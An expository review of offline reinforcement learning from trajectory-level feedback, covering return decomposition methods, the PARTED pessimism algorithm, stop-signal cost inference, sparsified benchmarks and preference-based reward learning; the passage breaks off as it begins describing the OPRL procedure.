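# Offline reinforcement learning without per-step rewards: methods, evidence and limits

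## What it means to learn offline without a reward at every step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without trying actions itself, and has to find a way of acting that does better than the recorded behaviour. Most offline methods assume that every recorded step has its own reward, but many datasets have no such rewards. A hospital may record whether a patient recovered, or a robotics lab whether the arm got the cup off the table, without anyone scoring the decisions in between.

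### A robot, a cup and a fixed dataset

When a robot arm must pick up a cup, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the joint angles, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cup. An *action* is one motor command. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_H, a_H$. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps, so a run with ten commands a second for ten seconds has a horizon of 100.

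A *per-step reward* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The arm might get a small reward for bringing the gripper closer to the cup and a large one for lifting it. The *return* is the sum of these rewards along the trajectory. It can vary between attempts because the cup may slip, so the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, adds an assumption that is very important here: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

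In online reinforcement learning, a robot arm learning to pick up a cup would try, drop it, adjust and try again. In offline learning, a *behaviour policy* has already produced all the data. This policy may be a human with a remote control, an old controller, or a mixture of several policies. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as the clearest case for working this way. A half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients, but records of what physicians did and what happened next already exist. For robots, the argument is more about the effort of collecting data, since a skill that works in every kitchen needs far more trials than anyone wants to run again for each new task.

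### Where the reward enters

Many offline methods rest on a value function. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the return that the arm can expect from this point to the end if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each value to the value one step later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks there, and the value after the last step is zero. Levine and colleagues also multiply the second term by a discount factor, which matters little over a short fixed horizon. For each recorded step, training computes the right-hand side with the current estimate of $Q$ and adjusts the left-hand side towards it. Q-learning, the best-known version, replaces the average value over $a'$ with the highest value of any available $a'$, so it estimates the values of the best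 policy instead of those of a given $\pi$.

The per-step reward $r$, the first term on the right, is the only term that contains information about the task. If the dataset doesn't record $r$ and someone fills in zeros, then $Q = 0$ everywhere solves the equation and every policy looks equally good.

### What goes wrong without new trials

The other term on the right is a problem even when every reward is recorded. It needs the value of $a'$, the action the *new* policy would take in the next state, but the dataset contains only actions the behaviour policy took. Suppose nobody in the records ever snatched the cup by its rim at full speed. The network that represents $Q$ will still output a value for that action, and no recorded step corrects it. Because the policy is trained to choose high-value actions, it drifts towards those whose values are overestimated. If the arm were learning online,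 it would try the snatch and drop the cup, and the value would fall. Offline, the error goes uncorrected and spreads into the targets for earlier steps.

Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which this happens to a standard algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. During training, the policy's actual return climbs and then drops sharply. Enlarging the dataset generally does not prevent the drop, even though it looks like ordinary overfitting.

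A second difficulty is that the policy can reach states the data does not cover. Even a policy that only copies good behaviour makes small errors, and each one can move the arm into a state missing from the records, where the policy makes more. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result on imitation. If a copied policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its mistakes over a run of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If experts label the states the policy itself reaches, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. At $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second allows about one per run.

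How severe these problems are depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data include the states and actions that the target policy would visit. The usual measure is a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a state and action to how often they appear in the data. If a good policy has the gripper above the handle at step 40 in half of its runs, and only one in fifty recorded runs does, the ratio there is 25. If the target policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite.

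The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means giving low value to actions the data do not support. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply this directly in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*. They estimate the value of each action, subtract a penalty for the estimate's uncertainty, and have the policy choose actions using the lowered values. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists related methods, including keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy, deliberately underestimating values, and penalising actions on which an ensemble of models disagrees. According to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a pessimistic method in theory needs data covering only the region that the target policy can reach, whereas other analyses require full coverage.

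Pessimism can also limit improvement, because a policy kept close to a poor behaviour policy may itself be poor. Levine and colleagues give the example of data collected by acting uniformly at random. Such data cover every action, so there is little risk of the new policy choosing one that is missing from the data, but a rule that keeps it statistically close to the old policy forces it to keep acting at random. Pessimism also cannot produce a successful grasp if no recorded run comes close to one.

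Offline learning is worthwhile because of *stitching*, the combination of good parts of different trajectories into behaviour that no single trajectory shows. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) explain it with paths in *D4RL*. If one recorded path runs from A to B and another from B to C, a policy can travel from A to C, even though no recorded path does. For the arm, one run may contain a clean approach and a dropped cup, and another a clumsy approach and a steady lift. The Bellman equation joins the two runs wherever they pass through the same state. But the learned policy can favour the clean approach over the clumsy one only if the feedback distinguishes them, and missing per-step rewards make that harder.

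### What the records hold instead

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare the two kinds of dataset. A run is recorded as $(s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H, r_H)$ with per-step rewards, and as $(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H, R)$ with trajectory-level feedback, where $R$ is a single number at the end. Researchers working on language models call these process supervision and outcome supervision, respectively.

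The label $R$ can be a **noisy total**, a number that equals the sum of the unseen per-step rewards on average, though perhaps not on any given run. Xu and colleagues mention the energy a car uses on a drive, the clicks an advertisement draws over some period and the distance a robot runs. Each of these adds up over time, and measuring the total at the end is easier than scoring every moment.

A **terminal success label**, a one or a zero given at the end, is more common. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give the examples of a patient who recovered, a proof that a checker accepted and a task that eventually succeeded. Many robot datasets have these labels because checking whether a cube is off the table takes one line of code, while deciding how much each wrist movement contributed takes an expert hours.

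A **pairwise preference** contains even less information. A person looks at two completed runs, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks one. These choices don't fix a scale for the returns. Ren and Xie note that adding the same amount to the return of every trajectory leaves all the comparisons unchanged. This does no harm when choosing a policy, because the ranking of policies also stays the same. But turning choices into scores requires a statistical model of how people choose.

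Last, a **stop signal** marks the first violation of a safety rule. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, study runs that a supervisor ends at the first unsafe step. The signal is a cost instead of a reward, and the learner maximises its return subject to a limit on expected cost. They generated 5,000 episodes in each of two simulated settings. An automatic monitor ended a highway drive when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and ended a robot-arm run when the arm's tip entered a spherical danger zone. The record shows where the drive ended, but not which earlier lane change made the near-collision hard to avoid. Human safety drivers and plant operators produce records of this form when they brake or press an emergency stop, but the monitor in these experiments was a program that detected violations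 without error.

These labels differ in how precisely they determine the underlying reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than emergency stops do, because a stop constrains only the states and actions along the halted run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies an option between one label per step and one per run, in which annotators divide a drive into a few stretches and give each a thumbs up or down.

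### A late signal and a hidden one

Some scores can be determined from the final state alone, while others depend on the path taken to reach it. This difference matters more than the format of the feedback, and sorting feedback by format misses it.

If success depends only on whether the gripper holds the cup at the end, it can be determined from the last state. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is zero until step $H$, and the Bellman equation holds unchanged. The reward is unambiguous, although it comes late and must be propagated back through a hundred updates, each of which can introduce error.

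Suppose the score also counts how cleanly the arm moved. A run has two steps. In the first, the arm either reaches the cup cleanly, for a reward of 1, or knocks the table on the way, for a reward of 0. Either way, the gripper ends up in the same position around the cup. In the second step, the gripper closes, for a reward of 1. With per-step rewards, the Bellman equation gives the clean approach a value of $1 + 1 = 2$ and the clumsy one $0 + 1 = 1$, which match the total scores of the two runs.

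If the per-step rewards are removed and each run's total is recorded at its last step, the same action in the same state carries a reward of 2 in one run and 1 in the other. With equal numbers of each kind of run in the data, a fitted value function settles on the average, 1.5. One step earlier, both approaches then receive $0 + 1.5$, so the values no longer favor the clean one, and adding more runs does not restore the difference.

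A plain success label would not have caused this confusion. Only success would have counted, and both runs end in a grasp, so both approaches would correctly get a value of 1. If the knock had sometimes toppled the cup, the state after the first step would have shown the toppled cup, and the Bellman equation would have given the clumsy approach a lower value.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, formally describe a score on a whole trajectory as, in general, a non-Markovian reward, meaning that the current state and action do not determine it. In the worst case, recovering it requires going through every possible trajectory, and with only two actions and a hundred steps there are $2^{100}$ action sequences. The best policy may also need to remember the past, as *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic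 Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, if a run can include one knock against the table but fails at the second, the right speed for the arm depends on whether it has already knocked the table, which the gripper's position does not show.

The common solution is to assume, as Ren and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do, that the score is at least approximately a sum of per-step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. This makes the two-step example solvable again, because the runs differ only in the approach, so the missing point must belong there. Return decomposition builds on this idea by fitting per-step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. The assumption is close to true by definition for distance, energy and clicks, but it is made for convenience when the score is a human's overall impression of a run. It fails for a score that is 1 only if every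 stage succeeded, an example that Ren and Xie analyse, because the per-step terms multiply instead of adding.

Whether a score counts as terminal or depends on the whole trajectory is partly a matter of what the state includes. Gelo and colleagues' stop signal counts as terminal because the state where the drive ends includes the distance to the next car. If the state of a proof in progress is everything written so far, the final state contains the whole trajectory, so any score can be computed from it. But two proofs that have diverged never reach the same state again, so parts of them can't be stitched together, and covering the final state requires covering the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that the concentrability coefficient for whole trajectories can be exponentially larger than the one for single states and actions.

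### The benchmarks

Much of the experimental work uses two public collections of data. D4RL, from Fu and colleagues, pairs recorded datasets, typically of about a million steps, with simulators for testing the policies trained on them. Its most common tasks are AntMaze and three that use simulated running and hopping robots. The data for those three come from partly trained policies, alone or mixed with expert runs. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a single point for reaching a goal, and the recorded paths need to be stitched together. *GoldenStart* (2026) still used AntMaze as a test.

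*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents Robomimic, which has eight manipulation tasks, five simulated and three on real robots, with a binary reward for completing the task. The data come from human operators of varying skill and, for two of the tasks, from partly trained policies. Most of the policies' attempts fail. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) count 244 successes in 1,500 attempts at lifting a cube and 716 in 3,900 at the harder task of moving a can.

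The D4RL running tasks come with per-step rewards, so researchers who want to study late feedback make a *sparsified* version. They replace the last reward in each trajectory with the whole return and set the others to zero. States and actions stay the same, so the two versions differ only in their rewards. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They warn that it "might break Markovian dynamics", and they added a test on a maze task whose sparse and dense rewards are both Markovian.

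The warning matters because sparsifying a running robot's data creates the same problem as writing the totals at the last step did for the arm and the cup. Omori and colleagues distinguish sparse from sparsified data by their reward values, which are zero or one in Robomimic and arbitrary totals in sparsified D4RL. The larger difference is that a cube's height in the last frame shows whether the lift succeeded, while a running robot's last pose reveals very little about how well it ran for the thousand steps before. Poor results on sparsified data may therefore mean that an algorithm handles late rewards badly, or that its equations cannot represent the reward.

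## Recovering per-step rewards from the score of a whole trajectory

If a trajectory's score is the sum of its per-step rewards, those rewards can be estimated from enough scored trajectories. Similarly, if shop receipts list the items bought but show only the total, you can find the price of one item by comparing two baskets that differ only by that item. Return decomposition estimates a reward for every recorded step and adds these estimates to the dataset. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the result.

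### Fitting rewards to totals

The basic version is a regression. Let $R_i$ be the recorded return of run $i$, out of $N$ runs. The method looks for a reward function $\hat r$ that minimises

$$L(\hat r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(R_i-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r(s_{i,h},a_{i,h})\Big)^2$$

In practice, $\hat r$ is a neural network that takes one state and one action as input. Training adjusts its weights until the sum of its outputs over each run is close to that run's recorded total.

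As a small example of what this can do, suppose a run has two steps, and the policy picks action A or B at each step. Nothing else varies, so the state is just the step number. The dataset holds three runs: AB with a return of 1, BA with a return of 2, and BB with a return of 0. It contains no AA run.

AB and BB differ only in their first action, so A must earn 1 more than B at step one. BA and BB differ only in their second action, so A must earn 2 more than B at step two. Adding both gains to BB's return of 0 predicts a return of 3 for AA. A policy trained on the fitted rewards would therefore choose AA, which has a higher return than any trajectory in the data. Stitching is possible here even though the data contain only total returns.

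The totals leave one quantity undetermined. For any number $c$, these rewards fit the data perfectly:

$$\hat r_1(A)=1+c,\quad \hat r_1(B)=c,\quad \hat r_2(A)=2-c,\quad \hat r_2(B)=-c$$

The $+c$ at one step and $-c$ at the other cancel in every two-step run, so no amount of data will reveal $c$. This is harmless for choosing actions, because $c$ shifts A and B by the same amount. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the best policy stays the same if the estimated values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state. But $c$ can mislead anyone who reads the fitted rewards as an explanation. With $c=10$, step one looks responsible for all the success and step two looks very harmful.

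The fit also doesn't test its main assumption, that returns are sums of per-step rewards. Apart from $c$, there are three unknowns and three totals, so the regression matches the data exactly even if that assumption is false. Suppose choosing A twice jams the machine, so AA scores 0. The dataset would be the same, and the fit would still predict 3 for AA.

Real problems have far more unknowns than labels. A simulated running robot may take a thousand steps per run, which gives one label for every thousand state-action pairs. Ren and colleagues call the regression ill-posed for this reason. Some reward functions match every trajectory's total but are useless for training a policy. Several methods address this problem by changing what they fit.

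### Equal shares, changing predictions and random samples

The simplest method is uniform redistribution, which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng introduced in 2020 as IRCR. It gives each state-action pair the average return of the trajectories that contain it. Dividing by the number of steps puts the result on the scale of a per-step reward.

In the example, A at step one occurs only in AB, which scored 1. B at step one occurs in BA and BB, whose scores average 1. Uniform redistribution therefore assigns A and B the same reward at step one, where the true difference is 1. At step two it does assign A a higher reward, 1 compared with 0.25 for B.

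B at step one looks as good as A because its average includes BA, whose high score came from the second action. If the dataset held two runs of BA for every one of AB and one of BB, the average for B at step one would be 4/3, and the method would rank B above A, the better action. B would be getting credit for what the behaviour policy tended to do next. Least squares avoids this problem here because it matches all three totals exactly, however often each sequence occurs.

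An online learner would soon correct the mistake because it is indifferent at step one, so it would sometimes try AA and receive 3. With one run of each kind, the average for A at step one would be 2, against 1 for B. An offline learner can't make this correction because it can't collect the missing AA run.

RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) trains an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict the final return. It then credits each step with the change in the prediction. In a chess game, for example, if White's estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% after a move, the 40-point drop is attributed to that move.

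In the example, suppose the prediction starts at 0 and, after each step, equals the average return of the recorded runs that began that way. The prediction is 1 after a first action of either A or B, so each gets a credit of 1. The second action then gets 0 in AB, +1 in BA and −1 in BB. B at step two therefore gets 0 in one run and −1 in another, although the state is the same. Lin and colleagues point out the general problem that a reward made from differences between successive predictions still depends on the history.

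A value function that receives only the current state and action has to average the two, which gives −0.5. The parts then sum to 0.5 for both AB and BB, instead of 1 for AB and 0 for BB.

Lin and colleagues' method, Diaster, cuts a run in two at a random point and trains a network so that its scores for the two pieces add up to the return. It then subtracts the score of each opening from the score of the opening one step longer, and a second network averages the results into a reward for each state and action. Because the first network also scores the piece after the cut, the two-step example gives the same equations as least squares, and Diaster recovers both differences.

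Lin and colleagues add that the score of a piece of a trajectory can be any function of that piece. This relaxes the assumption that returns are sums, but only where the scores of the opening and the ending add up to the return approximately. If they add up exactly at every possible cut, and any opening can precede any ending, the return must be a sum of per-step terms.

Ren and colleagues started from a practical difficulty. To compute the least-squares loss for one label, the network has to evaluate every step of the run. Their randomized return decomposition, or RRD, draws $K$ of the $H$ steps at random, adds up their estimated rewards and multiplies by $H/K$. This gives the right sum on average, but the noise from sampling adds a term to the squared error:

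$$L_K=L+\mathbb{E}\left[H^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{H-1}\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the estimated rewards within a run, so the added term penalises rewards that vary from step to step. The term vanishes at $K=H$, leaving plain least squares, and at $K=1$ the solution is uniform redistribution. Ren and colleagues used $K=64$ for runs of up to a thousand steps. For a thousand-step run, this makes the penalty about 1/68 as strong as at $K=1$.

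The penalty improved results on most of the simulated running tasks that Ren and colleagues tested. They compared it with a version that subtracts the penalty to minimise the original least-squares loss, which matched the totals more closely but produced worse policies on those tasks. Too much smoothing can also hurt. Larger values of $K$ generally did better than small ones, although going beyond 64 brought a clear gain only on HalfCheetah. In the two-step example, $K=1$ completely hides the difference at step one.

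RUDDER performed worse than RRD in the same tests. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a distant return and to RUDDER's need for runs from the current policy, which a fixed dataset cannot supply.

The table shows what each method learns from the three runs. If returns are sums, the true totals are 3 for AA and 2 for BA.

| Method | A minus B at step one | A minus B at step two | Total for AA | Total for BA |
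|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Uniform redistribution | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Differences of predictions, averaged over histories | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Diaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

### Adding assumptions about the reward

Another way to choose among the many reward functions that fit the trajectory scores is to assume that similar states and actions have similar rewards. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) does this by modeling the reward function as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A neural network supplies the average reward $\mu$ for each state and action, and a formula called a kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two steps are correlated.

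A Gaussian process needs a target at each step, and the data contain only totals. Xiao and Yu construct the target for step $i$ by taking the return and subtracting the current estimates for all the *other* steps:

$$\tilde r_i = R-\sum_{h\neq i}\mu_h$$

Training then raises the likelihood of these targets. Xiao and Yu show that ordinary least squares is the special case where the kernel treats all steps as unrelated and there is no noise.

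In their formula for the targets, the error at step $i$ is $\tilde r_i-\mu_i$, which equals $R-\sum_h\mu_h$, the error in the total, so it is the same at every step. They also describe the method as pooling the errors of different steps, so that an error late in the run can correct an estimate early in it, but the formula does not fully support this.

The kernel changes how far each step's reward estimate moves in response to the trajectory's score. If two steps are nearly identical, their estimates each move about half as far as the estimate for a step that resembles no other. This may well be a sensible way to spread the correction, but the data still contain no evidence about which step was responsible for the score.

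The method beat RRD and uniform redistribution on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. Xiao and Yu write that they picked those four because not all such tasks suit a model of correlated rewards. The kernel that did best on three of the robots did worst on the fourth, a two-legged walker. The computation also grows with the cube of the trajectory length.

A method can also make assumptions about which parts of the state matter. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Reward* that a regression on the raw state picks up features unrelated to the reward. With few labels, some of these features will match the returns by chance. Their method, LaRe, has a language model read a description of the task and write a short program that computes a few relevant quantities from each state and action. The least-squares fit uses only these quantities.

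On some tasks the resulting policies outperformed policies trained on the true per-step rewards. Qu and colleagues conclude that fitting the final return alone may not be enough. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding on the smoothness penalty. In both cases, the improvement came from restricting the reward function in a way that the totals alone could not.

All of these experiments were online. IRCR, RUDDER, RRD, Diaster, the Gaussian-process method and LaRe were designed for policies that keep collecting new runs with new scores, and the papers on the last four report only experiments of that kind. Xu and colleagues surveyed the earlier methods and found none for fixed data. The online results show that redistributed rewards work when the policy can try the actions to which the method gives high rewards. With a fixed dataset, there are no new scores to correct a reward that the method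 has set too high.

### Adding pessimism for fixed data

Xu and colleagues' PARTED algorithm combines least-squares decomposition with pessimism. They present it as the first offline method for trajectory-level scores that comes with a guarantee.

When the data include per-step rewards, an algorithm of this type needs one regression for each step. It works backwards from the end of the run. At step $h$ it already has an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the value of each next state, so it can add the recorded reward and fit the sum. Without the recorded reward, PARTED has to split the job. One regression fits rewards for all the steps at once, from the totals of whole runs. Separate regressions, one for each step, then predict the value of the next state. PARTED puts the pieces together as

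$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\widehat{(P\hat V_{h+1})}(s,a)-\beta_1 b^{r}_h(s,a)-\beta_2 b^{v}_h(s,a)$$

The second term is the predicted value of the next state. The last two terms penalize uncertainty, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strongly. PARTED then raises any negative value to zero and caps the rest at the largest return still possible. At each state, the policy takes the action with the highest resulting value.

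The penalty $b^v$ is the usual one, and it shrinks as the data include more examples of similar states and actions at that step. The penalty $b^r$ is new, and a simple example shows why PARTED needs it. If a dataset has a thousand runs of AA and a thousand of BB, each action appears a thousand times at each step, so any penalty based on counting steps will be tiny. But the data don't show how the return of AA divides between its two actions.

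PARTED detects this by looking at how the steps vary together. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be one long list of numbers that describes all the steps of a run, and let $\Phi_h(s,a)$ be the same list with everything but step $h$ set to zero. The penalty is

$$b^r_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\Phi_h(s,a)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Phi_h(s,a)},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau}\Phi(\tau)\Phi(\tau)^\top$$

Suppose the description has one indicator for each action at each step, and $\lambda=1$, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem. If the data contain only copies of AA and BB, $b^r$ stays above 0.7 no matter how many there are.

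The theorem assumes full coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy explores well enough for every direction of $\Phi$ to vary in the data. Xu and colleagues say that the assumption could be weakened and that they kept it to simplify the presentation. Under this assumption, the bound on PARTED's error has one more factor of $H$ than the bound for data with per-step rewards. Xu and colleagues report no experiments.

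The assumption has a problem that the paper does not mention. In the two-step example, adding the constant $c$ to both rewards at step one and subtracting it from both at step two changes no total, so $\Phi$ never varies in that direction. Even with unlimited runs of all four kinds in the dataset, $b^r$ falls only to 0.5.

The problem extends beyond this example. Xu and colleagues state the theorem for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. Because the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one, a linear function of these features can always express a constant. With two or more steps, adding a constant to the reward at one step and subtracting it at another leaves the trajectory's total unchanged, so the assumption as written cannot hold.

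In PARTED, the multiplier $\beta_1$ grows with trajectory length and, slowly, with dataset size. If $b^r$ does not shrink, the penalty can exceed every estimated value. The penalized values are then all negative, and raising them to zero leaves all actions tied.

The flaw looks simple to repair, at least in the example. If the reward of B at step two is defined as zero, the runs AB, BA and BB determine the other three rewards. So the flaw is probably in the formulation, not in the idea of a separate penalty for uncertain credit. But the theorem needs restating, and without experiments there is no direct evidence of how PARTED behaves on real data.

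### Turning a stop signal into a cost at every step

Gelo and colleagues ran offline experiments with costs in place of rewards. Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), starts from simulated drives and robot-arm runs. A monitor stopped any run at its first unsafe step. Each run has a label $C$, which is 1 if the monitor stopped it and 0 otherwise.

RCI uses RUDDER's approach. An LSTM processes a run step by step and outputs a prediction $\hat C_h$ of the label, and each step's cost is the change in the prediction:

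$$\tilde c_h=\hat C_h-\hat C_{h-1}+\delta_h,\qquad \delta_H=C-\hat C_H$$

The correction $\delta_h$ is zero except at the last step, where it makes the costs add up to the label. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when a car changes lanes, the lane change is assigned a cost of 0.5.

BCQ-Lagrangian, an existing offline method, then trains the policy. It keeps the policy's actions close to those in the data and penalizes cost, increasing the penalty whenever the average cost exceeds a set limit.

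The 5,000 episodes in each environment came from policies trained to earn reward and ignore safety, so the cars drove aggressively and often came too close to others. Gelo and colleagues compared RCI with three alternatives that used the same policy training:

- *Reward-Only* ignored costs.
- *Sparse* used the original label, with the whole cost at the step where the monitor intervened.
- *Hazard* used a classifier to estimate how likely each state and action was to appear in an unsafe run, and how likely it was to be the point where the run stopped.

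RCI had the lowest violation rates in both environments. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold improvement but do not say which alternative they are comparing it with. On the highway, return did not differ significantly between RCI and the policy without a safety limit ($p=0.35$), but with only a handful of training runs per method, the test could easily miss a moderate loss of return.

The advantage held for data from the aggressive drivers, from random driving and from an equal mixture. In two further tests, both on the highway only, Gelo and colleagues corrupted the labels. In the first, they moved the stop point of each unsafe run by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the second, they flipped the labels of 20% of the runs, so that some unsafe drives counted as safe and some safe drives were given a stop at a random moment. Violations increased less under RCI than under Sparse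 or Hazard. These tests are the closest the paper comes to human supervision, because the monitor in the main experiments never made a mistake. Real supervisors may err more systematically, for instance by always braking late in heavy rain.

However, Gelo and colleagues used the simulator to choose which policies to report. For each method, they trained three policies at each of five cost budgets and reported the one of these fifteen with the fewest violations, measured with 1,000 new simulator episodes and the true safety labels. All methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. But someone with only recorded drives would have to either let all fifteen policies drive, including the dangerous ones, or choose without knowing their violation rates. The reported rates are therefore probably lower than an offline user would get.

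### Why the right total does not mean useful credit

Gelo and colleagues prove that RCI's costs leave the problem unchanged, and they stress that this holds however inaccurate the predictor is. The costs of every run add up to its label, so each policy has the same expected cost as before. The same policies therefore stay within the budget, and the same one is best.

The theorem guarantees that redistribution keeps the original goal, but it gives no reason to think that the new costs are easier to learn from. If a predictor always outputs zero, the correction puts the whole cost on the final step, which reproduces the sparse label exactly. A predictor that outputs random numbers also satisfies the theorem, because the correction makes up the difference between the predicted costs and the trajectory's total.

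An accurate predictor also does not guarantee useful credit. The last frame of a stopped drive shows the near-collision, so a network can predict the monitor's intervention from that frame alone. If it output zero until that frame and then one, its predictions for complete runs would be perfect, but its costs would again be the sparse label. The loss given by Gelo and colleagues scores only the prediction for the complete run, so it does not rule this out. RCI helps only if the network's prediction starts to rise earlier, as the danger develops.

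In the experiments, it apparently did. Plots show the cost each method learned for different positions on the road. Under Sparse, the cost was close to zero except at the point of near-collision, even where the car was already dangerously close to others. Under RCI, it rose gradually as the car approached traffic. These plots and the lower violation rates are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

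Averaging and discounting during training also weaken the theorem's guarantee. RCI's costs depend on the whole history of a drive, but the network that estimates future cost receives only the current state and action. If the state omits something relevant about the history, the network averages costs across different histories, and these averages need not add up to the label, as in the two-step example. The theorem also concerns plain sums, whereas training discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost counts for 0.90 at step 10 but 0.61 at step 50. Moving cost to earlier steps therefore raises a run's discounted total cost and can change which policies fit the budget.

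### Causes, and outcomes that are not sums

Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations, not causes. It identifies risky situations, but not necessarily the actions that made them risky. If traffic suddenly bunches up ahead, the prediction rises and RCI assigns the cost to whatever the driver did at that moment, even if the driver correctly braked.

This does little harm if the data also show what happens to drivers who don't brake in the same situation, because those drivers will do even worse. It does more harm when the data leave out the reason for an action. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the dataset doesn't record how sick each patient was. Patients who got the drug recover less often, so every method in this section will tend to give the drug a negative reward. More data of the same kind would not help, because the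 drug really is associated with worse recovery. Least squares avoided this confusion in the two-step example only because the recorded actions explained all the differences between the returns.

A separate problem arises when a run's score is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a two-step run scores 1 if its actions match (AA or BB) and 0 if they differ (AB or BA). If the data contain all four runs in equal numbers, a least-squares fit of per-step rewards predicts 0.5 for every run and gives A and B the same reward at each step.

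Differences of predictions can represent this outcome. The prediction is 0.5 after either first action, and the second action gets +0.5 if it matches the first and −0.5 if it doesn't, so all the totals are correct. But B gets +0.5 after B and −0.5 after A, and a policy that doesn't observe the first action can't use this difference. If the state at step two recorded the first action, the policy could use it, and least squares would also work, because the reward at step two could depend on the match.

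When a task succeeds only if every stage does, the additive fit predicts the wrong totals but can still rank the successful run first. Suppose AA scores 1 and the other three runs score 0. With equal numbers of each, least squares predicts 0.75 for AA, 0.25 for AB and BA, and −0.25 for BB. If the data contain no run of AA, every total is zero and there is no reward to redistribute. This is likely in long tasks, since a dataset may have many examples of each stage going well but none of all the stages going well in the same run.

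A model that multiplies per-step scores suits such outcomes better. Gelo and colleagues mention one such model, TraCeS, which learns safety scores from labels on whole trajectories. But it needs more labels from a labeller during training, so it does not work with a fixed dataset.

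## Learning a reward from comparisons between trajectories

Return decomposition divides a trajectory's total reward among its steps, but pairwise preferences don't include totals. Most preference-based methods instead infer a reward for each step from people's choices, using a statistical model of how people choose. They then train a policy on that reward.

### From choices to numbers

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people tend to prefer the run with the higher return, and that they do so more reliably when the gap is wide. For two trajectories with returns $R_1$ and $R_2$,

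$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If two runs have returns of 3 and 2, the first is preferred 73% of the time. This probability rises to 88% when the gap is 2, and it is 50% when the returns are equal. It depends only on the gap, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%.

The formula can also be used to recover differences in return from people's choices. In the two-step example, AB had a return of 1, BA a return of 2 and BB a return of 0. Suppose many people compare these runs and choose as the model predicts. They prefer AB to BB 73% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, is the gap of 1. They prefer BA to BB 88% of the time, which gives a gap of 2. Least squares found the same gaps from the totals, so enough choices would also lead to the prediction that AA is best.

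Recovering the gaps this way requires some disagreement. If everyone prefers BA to BB, increasing the estimated gap always improves the model's fit, so the choices show the order of the runs but not the distances between them. The choices also don't distinguish a careless judge from a small difference in return, because both produce splits close to 50-50.

### The two-stage procedure

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply this model to fixed datasets. Their method, OPRL, has two stages, reward learning and policy learning, which come to four steps in practice:

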